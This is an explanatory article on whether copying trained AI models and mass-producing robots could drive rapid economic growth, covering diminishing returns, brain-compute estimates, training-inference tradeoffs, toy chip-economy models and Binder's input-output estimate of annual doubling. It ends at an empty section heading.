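# Copying AI systems and robots as a source of rapid economic growth

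## Why the supply of workers limits growth

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Economists attribute production to workers, the machines and buildings they use, and the knowledge of how to combine the two. Factories can make more machines within months, but new workers take years to grow up, so the number of people has always limited how much use an economy can make of its machines. A trained artificial intelligence (AI) system, however, is a file that can be copied, and robots can be built in factories. Some researchers therefore expect that once AI and robots can do the work people do, an economy could add workers the way it now adds machines and grow many times faster than it does today. Others expect the change to be real but slow.

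### Machines without workers

A bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens gains something from an eleventh oven, since one can heat up while another cools, but it gains very little from a thirtieth. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it also happens when a whole economy adds equipment without adding workers.

The size of the effect depends on how much of production rests on people. The economist Anton Korinek gave the usual division on the podcast Clearer Thinking: labour, meaning the workers, takes home about two-thirds of the proceeds, and capital, meaning machines, factories and nearly everything else, gets the remaining third. The simplest textbook formula that fits those shares is

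output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Doubling both workers and machines doubles output, but doubling only the machines multiplies output by the cube root of two, or about 1.26. Doubling output with the same workforce takes eight times as many machines.

That formula assumes an "elasticity of substitution" of one, which means that machines can replace workers fairly easily as their relative costs change. This assumption is rather optimistic. When the elasticity is below one, plenty of one input makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. The table shows results for elasticities of 1 and 0.5, using the same starting shares.

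| Machines (same number of workers) | Output if substitution is easy (elasticity 1) | Output if substitution is harder (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 2× | 1.26× | 1.20× |
| 8× | 2.00× | 1.41× |
| 64× | 4.00× | 1.49× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.50× |

In the right-hand column, all the machines in the world could not raise output by more than half.

Investors notice this well before the economy reaches the limit. Even in the easier case, once the stock of machines has grown eightfold, one more machine adds only a quarter of what it would have added at the start, though it wears out just as fast. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, says people stop building factories and machinery when the return falls so low that they would rather spend the money. Damon Binder, a researcher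 at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that extra factories in today's economy would have nobody to staff them.

Output per person has still risen enormously, because people keep inventing better machines and methods. But inventing also takes workers, and even with these inventions, Shulman estimates that the world economy takes a couple of decades to double.

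### Why the workforce grows slowly

The world's population grows by about 1% a year, according to Shulman's interviewer in the 80,000 Hours episode. At that rate, its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, is about 70 years. A country can expand its workforce faster for a while by admitting immigrants or raising the retirement age, but immigration doesn't add to the world's total number of workers, and the retirement age can only rise so far.

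The supply of workers depends on skills as well as numbers. Shulman remarks that companies making advanced chips struggle to expand their workforce quickly even though the world has plenty of people. These companies lack workers with the right skills, which take years to acquire.

Behind this lie three limits, which the following round figures describe.

**Raising and educating a worker takes about 20 years.** A country that wanted twice as many engineers could retrain some adults, but to enlarge its whole workforce it would have to wait for children to grow up. Education also can't be copied from one person to another, so each new engineer has to learn calculus from the beginning.

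A full-time worker who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 23% of the time, so a post that needs day-and-night cover needs more than four people. At $100 an hour, 2,000 hours earn $200,000. Shulman compares this with an AI system that works all 8,760 hours and does close to a million dollars' worth of work. But even if people could give up sleep and leisure altogether, the labour supply would rise only once, by a factor of 4.4, and then go back to growing at 1% a year.

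**The investment pays off over decades, and an outside investor cannot own it.** At 5% annual interest, 38 cents grow into a dollar in 20 years, so a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 38 cents now. A worker who earns $50,000 a year for 40 years earns $2 million in all. Discounted at 5%, those earnings are worth about $860,000 on the day the job begins and about $320,000 on the day the worker is born.

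A future dollar is worth less today when other investments pay more. At 10% interest, a dollar received in 20 years is worth 15 cents today, compared with 38 cents at 5%. Shulman considers an economy in which machines return 100% a year, where that dollar would be worth roughly a ten-thousandth of a cent. Nobody in such an economy would raise a child as an investment, though people have children for other reasons.

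Investors have less reason to pay for a stranger's education than for a machine, because they cannot own the result. The owner of a machine can keep its earnings, sell it or pledge it against a loan. Someone who funds a stranger's education has none of these rights, since the graduate may move to another job, country or career, and a lender cannot seize a degree. The economist Milton Friedman (1962) argued in *The Role of Government in Education* that a child's general schooling also benefits fellow citizens who cannot be identified and charged. He observed that governments and non-profit institutions already paid for most education. By contrast, a company that trains an AI model or buys a robot owns it, and can expect to earn money from it as soon as it starts work.

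### Three ways to replicate a worker

Software has always been easy to copy, but decades of copying it have not caused rapid growth because, Shulman argues, computers could do only a small part of the work in an economy. They took over arithmetic from clerks, and the world now does billions of times as much of it, but additional arithmetic became less valuable because the rest of the economy did not keep up. He estimates that a doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about one-fifth of a doubling. Computers have been much like the extra ovens, and the case for faster growth depends on AI that can do the baker's job as well. Binder, who expects a great deal from such AI, wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to being able to do this and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

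Supposing the right system existed, "copying" it could mean three things, which differ a good deal in speed and cost.

Copying a trained AI model takes minutes. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a data link of 100 gigabits per second can transfer in under a minute and a half. The copy has everything the original learned, whereas learning alone takes a human worker 20 years.

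However, each working copy of a model needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. *Train Once, Deploy Many*, an analysis by the AI computing research group Epoch AI, estimates that each copy of a leading model needs a few dozen chips, while training the model takes tens of thousands. If suitable chips are idle, a new copy can start almost at once. Otherwise, someone must first make more chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

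Robots have to be built in factories. Binder compares a humanoid robot to a car, since both are made of metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, and estimates that one would cost tens of thousands of dollars if manufacturers made as many robots as cars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, which is modest next to a worker's annual wage. The software that controls a robot can spread in minutes, but every additional robot uses up parts, and a large increase in production first requires more machine tools and factories.

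### Measuring the computation

Running copies takes hardware, so much of the argument depends on amounts of computation. The basic unit is the FLOP (floating point operation), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does each second.

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model, and inference compute every time a copy does work. Running more copies therefore takes more inference compute but no more training compute. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). In an essay on AI "digital workers", Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

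Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing capacity sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which dates the data to January 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, compared with a doubling time of 70 years for the human population. The nine-month figure describes new sales, not the whole stock of chips.

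### How much computation a brain does

To turn chips into workers, many calculations use the human brain as a yardstick and put it at 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second. The usual source is Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated the question for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do;
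- taking a part whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scaling up to the whole;
- using the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound;
- looking at how much information moves around inside the brain, which he treated only briefly.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He found figures from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%.

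Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold spread, and his outer bound is another ten thousand times higher. Shulman judges a single H100 to be close to a human brain in operations per second, though it has less memory. That holds near the middle of Carlsmith's range. At 10^13 FLOP/s, one H100 would match about a hundred brains, while at 10^17 it would take about a hundred H100s to match one. Any estimate of the number of AI workers that divides the computing power of a stock of chips by that of a brain is therefore uncertain by the same factor of ten thousand.

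Carlsmith estimated how much computation would suffice, not how much the brain actually does or the least that a clever program would need. He assumed ample memory and fast connections between chips, but a shortage of either can limit a real system. He also warned that the way he found his experts may have favoured those sympathetic to lower figures. Most importantly, hardware as powerful as a brain is useless until someone has trained a model that can use it, and his estimate does not cover how hard that would be.

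### Three positions

Suppose someone trains such a model. Epoch AI argues that it could become a workforce with increasing returns, where doubling the chips would more than double output because it would allow both more copies and better-trained ones. Binder argues that an economy whose machines did all the work could double its physical output roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods. But Jones and Tonetti argue that growth would speed up only slowly over the coming decades, because the tasks still left to people would hold back everything that depends on those tasks.

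## The case that one trained AI system can become a workforce

Epoch AI's argument for increasing returns draws on earlier work in economics. Economists studied how copying workers would affect growth long before there were AI models worth copying, and they first considered copies of people.

### Copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before they learn to design an intelligent machine. He called such a model an upload. A copy of an upload would start with everything the original knew, so nobody would have to raise it or teach it a profession. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories built computers and bodies for them, if someone paid for the computers and bodies.

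Hanson expected loans to cover much of the cost of copying. An upload who works as a contract lawyer makes a copy, which borrows the price of its own hardware and repays the loan from its wages. Uploads who find this worthwhile keep copying themselves until lawyers' wages fall close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers could then be copies of the same person. Wages fall for ordinary people too, but total wealth rises. Hanson compared the cost of training the original to the cost of writing software, which a company pays once and recovers by charging more for each copy than it costs to make.

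Hanson later put numbers on the idea in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which takes a standard growth model, lets machines do any human job, and has computer prices halve every two years. Growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, cutting the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. This happens because labour starts getting cheaper as fast as computers do. Copying alone does not produce the jump. With computer prices held constant, the formula still gives growth of about 4.3% a year, even with machine intelligence.

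Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. When he instead let technology improve with production experience, shifting one percentage point of output from human labour to machines was enough to make growth accelerate without limit. A model this sensitive to small changes is poor evidence about when growth would accelerate.

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described the possible economic effects of a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two. He argued that growth accelerated for most of history because new ideas raised output, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. A duplicator would restore it, because extra output could again be used to make more people. Karnofsky thought the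 economy might then double every year or even every month until it ran short of energy or materials, though he acknowledged that researchers dispute whether past growth accelerated in this way.

In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, making a duplicate of one person takes ten units, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. If all output goes into making duplicates, the population grows by 10% in the first year. After about 48 years, each person produces ten units a year, enough to make one duplicate, so the population doubles every year. Copying without new ideas would keep the population growing at 10% a year. Growth accelerates in this example only because people keep having ideas, which Karnofsky noted may become harder to find.

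### Doubling the chips

A trained AI model offers a second route to acceleration because extra chips can both run more copies of it and train a better model. Shulman made this argument in 2023 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expressed it as a formula in Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* (March 2025), shortly before they left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

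Let T be training compute, I be inference compute, and f(T, I) be the amount of work the model does, such as the number of lines of code it writes at a given quality. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions.

The first is that twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, which do twice as much work. For some function g, then,

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

The second is that developers can exchange training compute for inference compute. If they cut training by a factor of x, they can keep output the same by raising inference by a factor of x^c, where c is a constant:

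f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This holds for any x, so x can equal T. Training then shrinks to one unit, and the right-hand side becomes f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, that equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is just a number,

output is proportional to I × T^c

Twice as many chips can double both I and T, which multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, or 2^(1+c). Suppose c is 1 and a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. Doubling only the computation for running the model doubles output, while doubling both quadruples it. The extra copies can start immediately, but the rest of the gain comes only when the better model finishes training.

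Developers have several ways to trade computing power used in training against computing power used to run the model. They can "overtrain" a small model, which means training it on far more text than usual until it matches a larger model that takes more computing power to run. They can also train a model with less computing power and let it attempt a problem many times, keeping the best answer.

### Why a human workforce cannot do the same

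Human economies can also have increasing returns, but Epoch AI attributes these to innovation. Doubling the number of people and machines doubles output with known methods, and having twice as many researchers also speeds up the discovery of better methods. Human workforces lack the gain from replication because each person must be educated separately.

Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who have each studied for five years, or 500 years of study in all. Twice as many engineers, each with twice the training, would need 200 × 10 = 2,000 years of study, four times as much. If the firm only doubles its education budget, it must choose between more engineers and better ones. An AI developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs, so doubling its training budget can improve every copy even if it also doubles the number of copies.

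Erdil and Besiroglu do not expect AI to replace workers this way soon. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil estimated that AI able to do every remote job would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed somewhat sooner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human work. Their argument is about what would happen once AI could replace workers this way, so it does not depend on that happening soon.

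### An economy that makes only chips

To see where increasing returns lead, Erdil and Besiroglu imagine AI systems that build computer chips and nothing else. The economy has K chips. A share q of them trains the model, and the rest run copies that make more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

The first equation sets the rate at which chips are added equal to the output formula, with (1 − q) × K as the inference compute. In the second, training compute builds up as the training chips run. In this model, nothing wears out and all output goes into more chips.

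They plot the case where c is 1, half the chips do training, and K and T both start at 1. It has an exact solution. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, and therefore K = (T² + 1)/2. Substituting that into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, whose solution is

T = tan(π/4 + t/4)

A tangent becomes infinite when its argument reaches π/2. Here that happens at t = π, so the stock of chips becomes infinite after about 3.14 units of time.

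| Chips (K) | Time reached | Time taken by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 2.64 | 0.21 |

Ordinary exponential growth would show the same number in every row of the last column. If the owners never trained the model further and set every chip to making chips, their stock of chips would grow exponentially, reaching 23 times its original size at t = π. Until about t = 2.2, they would have more chips than if they had kept training, because training uses half the chips and takes a while to produce a benefit.

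Epoch AI explains the acceleration informally by saying that whenever K doubles, T doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. This slightly overstates the acceleration. Training compute has to accumulate, so T ends up growing with the square root of K. If c = 1, each doubling of the chips therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4 instead of 2.

The unit of time in the equations has no fixed length. Besiroglu's rough estimate on the podcast was that the stock of chips could double in about a year, because an H100 costs about $30,000 and might earn a wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year if it could run software as good as a human brain. The first doubling in the table takes 1.05 units, so one unit would be roughly a year, and the toy economy would reach infinity in a little over three years.

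No economy can produce infinite output. Chips also need factories, purified silicon and electricity, which the equations leave out, and a result of infinity means only that the model no longer describes a real economy. Erdil and Besiroglu call several of their assumptions unrealistic and claim only a strong tendency towards accelerating growth. The mathematics does support that claim. If doubling the number of chips more than doubles the rate at which the economy makes new ones, growth speeds up until a constraint outside the equations stops the acceleration.

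### How well training replaces inference

The strength of the effect depends on c. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, based on earlier work at Epoch AI. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured, for several methods, how much training and inference compute could replace each other at constant performance. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

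| Method | Change in training | Change in inference | Implied c | Output from twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a language model | 16 times more | 5 times less | 0.6 | 3.0× |
| Removing unimportant parameters from an image model and retraining it | 5 times more | 10 times less | 1.4 | 5.4× |
| Looking further ahead in the board game Hex, strong players | 40 times more | 13 times less | 0.7 | 3.2× |
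| The same, weak players | 10 times less | 40 times more | 1.6 | 6.1× |
| Many attempts at a problem, answers costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more | 1.5 | 5.5× |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more | 2.0 | 8.0× |

The largest values, in the bottom three rows, come from developers training less and using more inference. The growth argument needs the reverse, where extra training reduces the inference each piece of work needs. But a model that already answers in one attempt cannot make fewer attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, on most tasks, 10 to 100 times more training would cut inference about tenfold, which puts c between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the chips would then multiply output by 2.8 to 4.

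Most later estimates rely on the same evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), drew on Erdil and Besiroglu's study and one earlier paper for a range equivalent to c between 1 and 2. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts their exchange at a rate of one for one but predicts diminishing returns. The two conclusions are compatible because that paper is about benchmark scores, while Erdil and Besiroglu count the work done at a fixed quality. Ten times the compute might add only a few points to a test score and still make each piece of routine work much cheaper.

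Newer data come from "reasoning" models, which use more inference because they write out long chains of thought before they answer, so there is more to save. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with the full amount reached with 111,300. He reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would make c 1.4, but the ratio of his two figures is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

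Even 1.2 is probably too high, since it is based on tokens instead of computation. A model with less training is usually smaller, so each token takes less computation. The appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that a model trained with ten times more compute takes about three times as much computation to run. With that correction, the less-trained models used about 4.5 times as much computation, and c is about 0.7. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, so better methods may account for some of the remaining gap.

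How companies divide their compute between training and inference gives a separate estimate of c. If output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute, a company gets the most from a fixed total when it uses c times as much for training as for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year when developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion, and that each training token took about three times as much compute as a generated one. The ratio of training to inference compute was therefore about 30 to 36, which implies a c of about 0.8 if OpenAI's split was optimal. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it was.

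A c of 0.6 to 1 therefore seems reasonable, and doubling the chips would multiply output by three to four. Any value above zero gives increasing returns, so the general claim doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it does require the exchange to keep working as models grow.

### Where the exchange runs out

Villalobos and Atkinson thought developers could save a factor of 100 to 1,000 by combining methods, but doubted that adding a third method to two would help much. In Hex, the trade-off disappeared as the programs approached perfect play.

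Developers have already used some of this room. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Developers may be able to shrink them much further. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied more than 100 language models and found that when users will draw many answers from a model, developers should make it much smaller and train it on far more data than the standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

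Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a limited range is enough. For example, suppose c is 1 and the exchange works only while T is between one and four times I. A company starts with one unit of each. If it doubles training and halves inference, output stays the same and the ratio of T to I rises to four. If it then quadruples inference, output quadruples and the ratio returns to one. The company now has two units of each, and it can repeat these steps at the larger size without leaving the permitted range.

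This works if the company can keep training compute (T) and inference compute (I) in proportion, but it can't do that in their own chip economy. The number of chips grows faster than training compute can accumulate, so the ratio of T to I keeps falling, and after about 14 doublings it is a hundredth of what it was. If the tradeoff between the two held only over a factor of 100, it would have stopped working by then, though the number of chips would already have grown more than 16,000-fold.

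The compute needed for a task also cannot fall indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a model needs at least about one operation to produce an original token, whereas the formula eventually implies fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses at least 100 billion operations per token, so at c = 1 training compute would have to double about 37 times to reach that minimum. The practical limit surely comes sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that more training eventually stops helping with a given task, and they claim increasing returns only for a certain number of doublings before that. Growth in the chip economy would then settle at a constant rate, which could still be much faster than its initial rate.

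### Worn-out chips and falling prices

The chip economy also assumes that chips last forever, but wear matters less than one might expect. If chips wear out at a rate of 25% per unit of time, half the rate at which the economy first produces them, the stock still becomes infinite, at t = 3.66 instead of 3.14. The stock would die out only if the rate of wear were at least about 2.4 times the initial rate of production. Below that, the AI model improves quickly enough for production to overtake the losses. These results are optimistic because the equations assume that every new model inherits all the training of the last.

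Prices are a more serious difficulty. The formula measures output in units of work, and Erdil and Besiroglu derive it with prices held constant, although they recognise that much more AI output could lower them. If a company doubles its chips and produces four times as much, but has to halve its price to sell it all, its revenue only doubles, as it would with constant returns at the original price. If the price falls by more than half, the company gets diminishing returns on its investment.

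On the podcast, the two explained why they expected demand to hold up. Besiroglu noted that average output per person is around $10,000 a year worldwide, while some people live on millions and still find things to buy. He expected most of the growth to come from new kinds of product, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. This is a good argument about the economy as a whole over time, but it is less useful for a single kind of AI work, such as translation, where customers may want little more however cheap it becomes.

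Shortages of other inputs can have the same effect as falling prices. At c = 1, doubling the number of chips quadruples the work they do. But if factories or electricity run short and that work yields less than twice as many new chips, growth no longer accelerates. Erdil argues that economists who expect such bottlenecks should say which tasks would lag, how much of the economy those tasks make up, and how poorly other things can replace them.

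## The case that an automated economy could double every year

Damon Binder's model includes the chip factories, the power stations and the machines that build both, all of which Erdil and Besiroglu's chip economy leaves out. Using government records of what American industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He doesn't assume better AI models, new inventions or increasing returns, so output in his model grows quickly but at a steady rate.

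### What has to copy itself

A robot that could assemble another robot from a box of parts would still depend on whoever made the parts. The motors need copper wire, the wire needs a smelter, the smelter needs ore and electricity, and all of these need machines that eventually wear out. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a machine system can produce itself. It is almost zero for a single robot but can be nearly complete for a large enough set of industries. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar therefore expect an array of factories that make parts for one another's machines to replicate together. To make more computer chips, for example, robots would have to mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes.

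Even a tiny gap in closure can eventually stop growth. Suppose a system makes everything it needs except one kind of bearing, and outside suppliers have a fixed capacity, enough for a system 20 times the present size. If the system doubles every year, it reaches that limit after about 4.3 years and stops growing.

NASA considered self-replicating factories long before suitable robots existed. In the summer of 1980, it sponsored a study at the University of Santa Clara. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), contains the study's proceedings. One chapter, *Replicating systems concepts*, proposed an automated factory on the Moon that people would control remotely. The factory would build copies of itself, which would build more copies.

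The study group argued that closure was plausible but didn't claim to have proved it. A proof would need a list of every distinct part in the factory, down to the screws, washers and springs, and a way for the factory to make each one. Nobody knew how small such a system could be, and existing designs were large. The idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters," according to a remark quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

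An existing industrial economy avoids the parts-list problem because it already makes its own screws and springs. If robots and AI could do everything its workers do, closure would be nearly complete, and the remaining question would be how fast the economy could grow.

In a paper that appeared in English in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy's output of all goods can grow together. In his model, industries make goods out of other goods by known methods, and all the output goes back into production. Workers enter only through the food and other goods they consume. Robots and chips fit this model better than people do, since factories can make more of them.

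### The calculation

Imagine an economy with a single industry, whose product serves as material, fuel, machine and building. It makes 1 unit a year. Running the industry and replacing worn-out equipment uses up 0.55 units, which leaves 0.45. Producing 1 unit a year requires 0.6 units of capital. If all the surplus becomes new capital,

growth rate = (1 − 0.55) / 0.6 = 0.75 a year

The new capital starts producing straight away, so growth compounds continuously, and doubling takes 0.693 / 0.75 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months. (The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

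With many industries, the same reasoning gives

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A is a table of what each industry uses up per unit of output, including wear, and B is a table of the capital it needs per unit of yearly output. Everything the economy makes goes either to cover what production uses up or to add the new capital that growth requires, with nothing left for people to consume. The growth rate g is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. In the one-industry case this is 0.45 / 0.6 again.

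The solution also fixes the proportions in which the economy must produce things. Suppose that making a tonne of steel a year uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel and requires one machine, while building a machine a year uses up 0.4 tonnes of steel and requires half a machine. Nothing wears out. An economy that builds two machines for every tonne of steel it makes uses all its steel. For each tonne, it needs two machines and adds two a year, a growth rate of 1. An economy that builds only one machine per tonne has 0.4 tonnes of steel left over. It needs 1.5 machines and adds one a year, so its growth rate is only 0.67.

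### What Binder finds

Binder uses input-output tables published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The most recent detailed set describes 402 industries in 2017. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but forecasting a familiar economy five years ahead is a much easier test than forecasting one that has been reorganised around making machines.

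Binder published the technical work as a series of posts, beginning with Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He matched 398 of the industries to data on their buildings, equipment and rates of wear, and added the roads, water systems and public power plants they rely on. He then replaced the workers with two new industries, one making robots and the other running data centres. The table gives doubling times calculated from his growth rates, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

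| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
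| Some output consumed | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, hence the estimate that it would double roughly every year. A coarser version of his method gives similar results for other rich countries. Assuming free labour and today's running hours, doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.

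An economy growing at the maximum rate would be very different from the American one. Construction would rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robot factories and data centres would together account for only about 2%, but their cost can still affect growth significantly. In Part 1, a tenfold increase in that cost cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the economy doubles in 18 months instead of 11, which is still very fast. In his August article, however, Binder says that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

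Computing could cost more than ten times as much as Binder assumes. He uses Carlsmith's middle estimate of the computing needed to match the brain, under which about five cents' worth of data centre replaces each dollar of annual wages. The top of Carlsmith's plausible range is a hundred times higher, which raises the five cents to $5. If wages made up 30% of output in the one-industry economy, replacing the workers would then add 1.5 units of capital to the original 0.6 and cut growth from 0.75 to about 0.21 a year. Doubling would take more than three years, even if the chips never wore out. Replying to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expected those costs to fall quickly.

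### Waiting and consuming

New factories take time to build, and meanwhile the materials in them produce nothing. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple way to work out the cost. If new capital in the one-industry economy starts work half a year after the industry produces it, the growth rate has to satisfy

g = 0.75 × e^(−0.5g)

The last term is there because the capital that comes into use today dates from half a year ago, when the economy was smaller. The solution is 0.565, so doubling takes 15 months instead of 11. A delay of one year raises the doubling time to 18 months, and a delay of two years raises it to 23. Builders use up materials gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time.

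Delays matter more as machines improve. With a one-year delay, machines ten times as productive would multiply the growth rate by only 3.3. At the speeds in Binder's table, though, delays of a few months aren't enough to slow annual doubling to an ordinary growth rate.

Consumption has a larger effect. Halving the share of output that goes into building more capacity halves the growth rate, so Binder finds that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

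Binder expects the owners of an automated economy to reinvest most of its output because they would be competing with one another. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. One reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Nobody would have to, since most of the output would be machines and factories, but somebody would still have to want those. Another reader suggested that the demand could come from arms races or attempts to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first reader replied, reasonably, that these are rather special scenarios.

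Binder has calculated how fast owners could expand, but his argument that they would choose to is much less rigorous. The introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes the similar criticism that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Getting there from today's economy

The annual doubling estimate applies to an economy that already produces goods in the right proportions. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so it would need several years to change over.

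Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change with 71 broader industries and an imaginary planner who allocates each year's investment and must keep consumption at today's level. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, because everything else needs energy and utilities grow more slowly than the other essential industries. The times below account for the cost of robots and computing but not for construction delays.

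| Utilities' output | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy now makes so little of them, but electricity is already a large industry, and power stations need a lot of capital. With half-year delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if plants run day and night, and the second takes another 2.3 years. In the slowest plausible case Binder reports, with 30% reinvested and one-year delays, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Stripping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, since most of them are homes or already produce things people need.

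He expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

A simpler calculation in Part 2 suggests that the size of the initial investment doesn't matter much. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into an automated sector every year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. With the smaller investment, the automated sector starts much smaller but grows at the same rate, so it reaches the same size after a few more doublings.

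All this assumes that no essential industry is unusually hard to expand, and the tables could easily fail to show one that is. Several readers of Part 1 suggested advanced chips, which depend on very complex equipment with long delivery times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long delays by starting more production at once. But he hadn't looked at the industry in detail, and he conceded that the problem might be hidden within a larger category. Even an input that makes up a small share of costs can hold up production if nothing can replace it, as in the example of the bearings.

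### An earlier estimate

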